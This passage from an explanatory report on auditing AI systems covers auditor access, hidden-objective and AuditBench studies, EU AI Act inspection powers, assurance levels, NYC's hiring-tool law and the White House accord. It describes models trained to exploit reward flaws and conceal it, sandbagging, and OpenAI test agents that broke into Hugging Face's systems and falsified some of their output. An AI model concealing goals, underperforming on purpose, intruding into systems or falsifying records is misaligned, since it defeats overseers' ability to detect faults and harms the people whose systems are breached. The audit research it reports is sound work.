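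The study also leaves untested much of the access that Casper and colleagues want. Its probes read activations, but they do not search with gradients, fine-tune the model or examine its training data. The diminishing returns from extra layers are therefore weak evidence about whether an auditor should have those powers. The study does show fairly convincingly that a single access rule for all audits would be wasteful for some questions and useless for others.

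### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers can also test the value of access by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, several of them Anthropic researchers, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models are often trained using a second model, called the reward model, which scores their replies, and training favours high scores. The team trained a model to exploit flaws in this scoring and to conceal that it was doing so. Its training data included invented documents describing about 50 of these flaws, such as higher scores for replies that used needless decimal places or recommended films.

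Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. These results are weak evidence for white-box access, although they are often taken as support for it. Only one team was limited to queries, and the success of a team with both weights and data doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

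In a follow-up study, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI agent played the same game with a chat window, tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data. It won 13% of the time, or 42% when researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The internal tools and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse elsewhere.

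*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and trained it to resist questioning. Simple black-box methods then almost never exposed the objective. However, one internal component became active when the model exploited quite different flaws, for example by adding decimals or recommending films. This is a promising clue, but the researchers already knew the hidden objective and ran no new auditing game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed it.

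*AuditBench* is a much larger test, and its results favour black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that gave the model many varied texts to continue, outside the normal chat format.

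White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training in concealment. On models with the stronger training in concealment, the tools lowered it by between three and four points. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often reported faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

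Part of the problem was the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, when a model cheated on programming tests, one tool identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might gain more from the same tools. An investigator using an activation oracle, a model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations, would have less technical output to interpret.

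None of the tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, although such a search had been one of the important methods in the original game. The results therefore give an auditor some reason to ask for training data before activations, but no reason to think that black-box access is enough to find every hidden fault. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that auditors could not reliably tell which models concealed their abilities, even with access to the models' internals.

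### What EU law lets inspectors see

EU law grants access in stages. When a notified body assesses a high-risk system under Annex VII of the AI Act, it can see the training, validation and test data as far as its task requires. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can request access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

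This order works well for a fairness gap, because outputs and data are usually enough to assess it. It works less well for manipulated answers, because an inspector could collect predictions for months and still detect the manipulation no better than chance. The inspector might reasonably argue that a method that cannot work is not a "reasonable means", but the annex does not settle whether that is so.

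Notified bodies that check AI in regulated products such as medical devices have the same rights. These rights rarely help with hiring tools, because the providers normally do their own assessments. The market surveillance authority is instead entitled to a high-risk system's source code under Article 74(13) if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found tests and checks of the provider's data and documents insufficient. The source code contains the instructions for running the ranking tool, but what the tool learned from old CVs is in the weights, which Article 74(13) does not mention. To get the weights, an authority would have to rely on its more general powers.

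The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises, including many that companies built on their own general-purpose models. Under the July 2026 amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, it can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, and it can inspect the company's premises and appoint independent experts to help. These rights belong to public authorities and notified bodies. An auditor hired by an employer, or a journalist, still depends on a contract or the company's goodwill for access.

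The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators of their most capable general-purpose models "appropriate" access, information and time. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" approaches but doesn't specify what access each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an interpretation.

| Standard in the code | Proposed access | When it might suit |
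|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with basic information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in abilities |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | A major leap, or a release that depends on the result |

The categories are broader than their names may suggest. Black-box access can include the model's written reasoning and a version without safety training, and grey-box access can include fine-tuning and some activations. The scheme is a proposal with no official force, but it would let evaluators compare the access they were given.

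Time may matter as much as depth of access, because white-box access is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to build a probe. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try obvious attacks, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

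### Secure access as a compromise

Much of the conflict disappears if the auditor can use a model's internals without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe a remote version in which the weights stay on the company's servers. The auditor submits her analysis to run there and receives the results. She could first develop the analysis on a mock model and mock data to which she has full access.

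Even if the weights stay on the server, someone may be able to reconstruct them from the right combination of results. Releasing a small part of the weights, however, may be fairly harmless. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet designed a remote system that is secure, flexible and comprehensive enough for a rigorous audit.

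Auditors can get deeper access by working on site, using the company's computers in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Charnock and colleagues add measures such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and permission to see only what the task requires. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may read. A summary would protect secrets well, but the auditor would need a way to check that it left out nothing important.

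These arrangements make leaks less likely, and other industries have used similar ones for years, so secrecy alone is a weak reason for refusing all deeper access. But they do not guarantee a thorough audit. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating a break-in by its agents, but could not query the main model involved. The company can also learn what the auditor is looking for from the logs that protect it, which could help a dishonest developer prepare for the next visit. With the ranking tool, the provider and the auditor could agree in advance which layers she may read, which analyses she may run and who decides whether a result is too sensitive to leave the building. If the provider alone decides, it can hold back an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

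## From findings to a verdict

An auditor rarely sees everything she asked for, but she still has to reach a conclusion. Suppose she finishes auditing the CV-ranking tool with three findings. The provider could not reconstruct the rankings of two of the 100 applicants she picked. She measured a recall of 91%, but the provider declared 92% in the instructions. The provider tested accuracy on version 3.1, but employers now use version 3.4.

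She has to decide which findings are material, meaning they could change what a reader of her report decides. The difference in recall probably isn't material, because the declared figure had a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The missing records may come from a trivial storage fault, but they would matter a lot if both applicants had complained about the tool. The version gap is material until somebody shows that version 3.4 ranks people about as well as 3.1. Accountants can often judge materiality by comparing an error with a company's profit, but the auditor of a hiring tool has to judge it by how the fault could affect applicants and employers.

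### Statements, corrections and redactions

The provider's head of engineering might assure the auditor in writing that version 3.4 changed only the screen layout. Auditors call a formal statement like this a representation. The auditor could test version 3.4 herself or accept the statement. If she accepts it, her report should list it as an assumption so that readers know the verdict depends on it.

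If the provider won't let the auditor check, she can report that she could not confirm the accuracy of the product on sale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. Because some refusals are legitimate, they also want a fair procedure for settling disputes over access.

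A correct finding can still mislead readers who apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might show that a company's main chatbot is well controlled and never see an internal version with wider permissions. She might test each part of a system separately and miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together. Or she might find the public website secure while the servers that store the model's weights are easy to break into. She therefore has to state in her report what she left out and why.

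The company normally sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditor missed and respond to her preliminary conclusions at fixed points in the process. They also want a record of its objections. The auditor should change her report if the company shows that the two missing rankings were in a backup, but not if it merely prefers "could improve" to "failed". Many comments fall between these two.

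The full report then goes to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public may get only a summary, which the company can write itself if the auditor attests that it is fair. Publishing only a summary protects trade secrets, but an applicant who reads it has to trust the auditor's judgement about what the company removed. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration until a standards body can set rules.

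### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries tell readers how far to rely on a conclusion by calling their assurance "limited" or "reasonable". For companies that develop the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how deep the check was, not how good the findings were, so an auditor could have very high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

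| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, sometimes a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with logits and written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the main systems; safety documents, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
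| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

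At AAL-1, auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and they cannot detect deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness, or a company that publishes only its best results, but probably not a secret training run.

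At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. A reader who believed the company would cheat at any opportunity might still not rely on the verdict when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that reader, because several teams would check the company independently. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

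In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor needs a record of what all the company's chips have been doing. A company with 100,000 chips running all year has 876 million chip-hours to account for. If the auditor could trace 98% of them, the remaining 17.5 million would still be enough to train a sizeable model. The records must also be very hard to forge, which requires cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and, at AAL-4, hardware that can confirm what it is running. These techniques are not ready for use at this scale. The top levels also need institutions that do not yet exist, such as a body that reads the unredacted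 reports and inspects the auditors' work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, so they have some stake in demand for audits. The column on trust is probably the most useful part of the scheme, because it helps a reader judge what a clean report does not rule out. Each level combines time, access and independence, but a real assessment may have a lot of one and little of another.

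### When a verdict expires

A verdict covers only the tool as the auditor examined it, so a change of settings can make the verdict out of date even if the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live certification", in which a certificate names the model version, settings and type of use it covers. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded pending review.

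How often something should be checked depends on how fast it changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Other industries have similar rules. An aviation company, for example, must apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems change much more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new check.

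The provider should compare each release of the ranking tool with the version the auditor examined, because small declines can add up. If a new check were required only when recall fell by more than one percentage point from one release to the next, a drop of 0.3 points per release would never trigger one. After seven such releases, recall would have fallen from 92% to 89.9%, below the 90% threshold. An employer could also ask for a new check if the tool moves to another country or type of job, or if applicants report a pattern of unfair rejections. But small updates should not each cancel the verdict, because then no audit would stay valid long enough to be worth commissioning.

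### The METR and Redwood investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, was already calling for deeper investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that, under METR's proposal, independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident.

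*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked with them under a contract with METR. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question.

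Under the agreement, the investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from its last week. OpenAI had publicly described related behaviour since May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

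#### Evidence

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search the company's systems. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the main model either.

The extra visits gave the investigators many more transcripts. By the end of the first, they had about 285, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To find out how much was missing, they later took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators had transcripts for the senders of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

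In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 99 to an agent in the larger set. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the messages. One miss in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, so 95% is reasonable but "well over" is a little generous. Many transcripts also lacked some of an agent's activity, and at least 96 contained output that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

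Some points rested on OpenAI's word, including its assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it had.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked what they could. They worried that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, which could make those agents' conduct look better than it was. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the researchers did not believe the model had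 deceived them, but could not confirm this.

#### Redactions and publication

METR took no fee, although OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about the main model's training and use, and the public report marks the omission.

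The first draft went to OpenAI on 1 August, and several rounds of comments followed. The investigators corrected errors, but they also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's feedback. The earlier drafts are private, so readers cannot judge how much these changes softened the report.

The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and could not confirm its claims. OpenAI had used the investigators' findings in its analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it may appear.

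The inquiry doesn't fit neatly into the four assurance levels. The interviews and the agents' unedited reasoning went beyond some of what AAL-1 requires, but six days on site is very little even for that level. The investigators gave "preliminary answers" to agreed questions and did not pass or fail the company against set criteria. METR has been careful with the word "audit". In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

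### Was it independent?

OpenAI called the work a "third-party assessment". Critics replied that nobody should call it independent, because the company had chosen the period, limited the questions, supplied the evidence and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of an official air-accident inquiry. The AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now the institute's chief scientist, as arguing that inspectors get to see nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

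The investigators' own account supports part of this charge. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stand by their substantive claims.

The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This wording was meant to let readers know whether the company had removed something important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. This protection is useful, but it covers only the investigators' conclusions on seven questions. OpenAI could have redacted material that mattered to another question, such as whether its safeguards were adequate, without making the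 statement false.

METR had worked under similar limits before. Its *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) discloses that a confidentiality agreement required METR to submit the text to OpenAI for review and approval. After METR evaluated GPT-5, staff member Lucas Sato listed the redactions, which included details of a checklist of assurances, and wrote that none had affected the conclusions.

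The critics seem right that the investigation lacked the independence that matters most for publication, since the investigators needed OpenAI's consent to publish non-public facts. That does not make the findings false. The investigators disclosed the restrictions, pressed for and got better data, and published conclusions that were unflattering to the company. Their report is fairly good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but very little evidence about whether OpenAI was managing the risk well. An outside arbitrator for disputed redactions would have made the published text easier to trust, but would not have expanded the investigation beyond its seven questions.

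## How the work is divided between developers, auditors and regulators

OpenAI decided what the METR and Redwood investigators could examine and publish, because they had no right to investigate without its agreement. A law can give those decisions to someone else. The table compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who can punish |
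|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act, with standards bodies filling in the detail | The provider for most listed uses, a notified body for some biometric systems | The provider, any notified body, and authorities that ask; the public sees a register entry | National authorities or the AI Office |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The city, which prescribes a calculation but no pass mark | An independent auditor whom the employer engages | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | The city |
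| The most capable general-purpose models | Mostly the developer, within the EU code of practice and US state laws | The developer, plus outsiders it lets in | The developer and, for models sold in the EU, the AI Office; the public often gets a summary | The AI Office and state attorneys general |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's board | Nobody |

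### The EU: self-assessment and notified bodies

The provider of the CV-ranking tool can carry out the whole conformity assessment itself, and no outsider has to see the test results before the first employer uses the tool. Under Annex VI of the AI Act, the provider checks its quality system against Article 17, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and enters the tool in an EU database.

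The same procedure covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education and border control. The exception is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A biometric provider may assess itself only if it has followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, for all the requirements. Otherwise it has to go to a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Only the quality management standard is in force in late 2026, so biometric providers cannot yet choose self-assessment. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, these providers will all need a notified body at about the same time.

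The reason given in the Act's preamble for self-assessment is that professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, while most listed uses carry different kinds of risk. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but under self-assessment a careless provider may not face an outside check until somebody complains or an inspector happens to choose its product. The market surveillance authority can then order a correction or withdrawal, and a provider that has broken its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two.

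AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure in the law for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the Act, makes clear that a high-risk label does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products. These manufacturers can assess the AI part themselves only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

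The amendment also introduces a list of codes for products, biometric systems and underlying technologies, so that a state can approve an organisation to assess facial recognition without approving it to assess AI in medical devices. Notified bodies that already check regulated products can assess the AI in them too, if their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk requirements for those products take effect.

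### The AI Office

A start-up that builds its ranking tool on another company's language model answers to a national authority. If the model's developer sold the tool instead, it would answer to the AI Office, which also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some kinds of AI in place of the AI Office, including AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice and AI provided by the police. An unrelated employer that uses the tool answers to a national authority whoever sells it.

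The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for conformity assessments of high-risk systems in its remit when the law requires a third party to assess them. However, the Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and are paid by the provider. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if a notified body does it badly. Few systems are likely to take this route, because biometrics is the only Annex III area that currently involves notified bodies, and most AI in regulated products falls outside the AI Office's remit. A face-recognition system that a company has built on its own general-purpose model might take it.

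The AI Office's investigative powers are much wider. It can request information, which a company may decline to give, or require it by formal decision. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a company to keep documents. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so if a developer has its engineers and servers in California, the power to order access to the system probably matters more.

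The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it decides there has been a breach. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. The AI Office can also impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be about €1.4 million a day.

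A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office oversees can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, a long time for software that may change every week. The amendment calls for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Most of the high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well the AI Office enforces them.

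### New York City: an audit without a pass mark

New York's Local Law 144, which has a poor record, applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Since the law sets no minimum ratio, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply, although it might be liable under federal discrimination law.

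The city's rules specify what the audit must report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what other evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

About five months after enforcement began in July 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers for signs of compliance. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, some may have sent the notice by email, and some may have posted a report that the students missed. Others may have had an audit and decided not to publish it.

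The law also lets employers decide, in effect, whether it applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose one employer gives the ranking score 51% of the weight, while another gives it 30%, with 40% for an interview and 30% for references. Both use the same software, but only the first needs an audit, and applicants can't tell which kind of employer they are dealing with. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

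Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.80. This is weak evidence that the tools were fair, because employers with low ratios had good reason not to publish them. If 100 employers commissioned audits, and the 30 with ratios below 0.80 kept them private, every published audit would show a ratio of at least 0.80. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published low ratio could help to start one. The law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement, so the total penalty is hard to predict.

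It is also awkward to hold the employer responsible, because it usually leases the tool from a software company, and neither it nor its auditor can normally see the training data or how the tool works. A city can regulate local employers but not developers based elsewhere. The EU Act puts most of the design duties on the provider, which at least has access to that information.

#### What the comptroller found

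The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 problems when they reviewed the same 32.

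Those 17 potential breaches show that the city's reviewers missed a lot. According to the comptroller, the staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Because the breaches were only potential, and one company may have accounted for several, they do not show that half the companies broke the law.

The auditors also made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's complaints line. The operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. *Null Compliance* had found no record of any complaint before its publication, but that proves little when calls are misrouted this often. Applicants also can't complain unless they know that a tool ranked them, and very few employers in the student survey had posted a notice.

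The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised better training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

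Enforcement may well improve, though the city will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. More staff will help the city read the audits that employers publish, but the definition will still let one employer conclude that it needs no audit for a tool identical to one that another employer audits.

### The most capable models

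Developers of the most capable models do most of the testing themselves and write many of the criteria. They also invite outside evaluators such as METR. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public information usually depends on an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence the timing and scope of the work and what gets published.

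Government institutes also act as outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers give it access. Its American counterpart signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor would struggle to obtain, and they do not need the developer's fees. But neither institute began with a legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so both had to keep the companies willing to cooperate.

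The EU comes closer to requiring outside tests. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice adds that qualified independent evaluators should do some of that work. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

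The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to help increase their number. A developer could advertise terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that nobody suitable had applied, so the AI Office would need to check the advertised terms as well as the result.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. The European Union's amendment describes such codes as having limited legal effect because following one does not create a presumption of conformity, although developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model and publish a summary if needed to manage the risk. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models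 up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

In the United States, some binding rules come from states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model must describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

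As signed, the California law did not require an outside audit. It penalizes a developer mainly for breaking its own published framework or misleading people about it, so a developer with a vague framework is less likely to be penalized than one with a precise framework that it sometimes fails to meet. A state could reduce this problem by specifying some of the framework's contents itself, such as which dangers a developer must test for.

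### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company promised that by 31 December it would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same day, each company must announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum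 internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor hired on 31 December could start a month before there are any standards to audit against. She could spend January reading documents and learning how the company works, or advise on the standards, though if she helped write them, she would later be auditing her own work.

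*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are voluntary, and the accord has no penalties. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, in Open Magazine, reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation. Until it does, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of the administration's goodwill. That may motivate companies that want government contracts, but a future administration might not care about missed deadlines.

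The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm to read its policies for three weeks and another could give a technical team six months inside its systems, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from stricter entry rules. But she is right about the gap, because the deadlines require only that a company hire an auditor.

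The accord extends outside auditing to all six companies, including Meta, which had stayed out of the EU code. Even a weak first audit would give each board a document written by someone outside the company. How much anyone else learns will depend on what the companies publish.

### Internal audit

The accord's internal team monitors model safety every day, which sounds more like the work of a risk or compliance team than of internal auditors. Large companies often divide the checking of their own work into three lines. At the ranking tool's provider, the engineers who build and test the tool would be the first line. A risk or compliance team would be the second, setting the rules for testing and approving exceptions. Internal auditors would be the third. They examine the work of the other two and report to the board, so the head of engineering can't suppress their findings or cut their pay.

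Internal auditors have some advantages over outsiders. They can see code, weights and messages without negotiating over trade secrets, they know which managers tend to skip steps, and they can check later whether faults were fixed. Signatories to the EU code are expected to make a senior manager, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management works.

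Internal auditors work for the company they assess, and their reports normally stay inside it. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting companies check "their own homework", given how this has turned out in other industries. If internal auditors report a serious fault just before a profitable release, the board may accept the risk, and people outside the company may never hear about it.

An outside auditor can still save time by using the internal auditors' work if she tests part of it. Suppose they have checked 200 software releases. She picks 20 at random, repeats the checks and agrees with their result every time. By the same reasoning as for any run of clean tests, they could still have been wrong about nearly 14% of the releases. This may be good enough for routine paperwork, but not for a control that prevents a disaster, which she should test herself.

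### Too few qualified auditors

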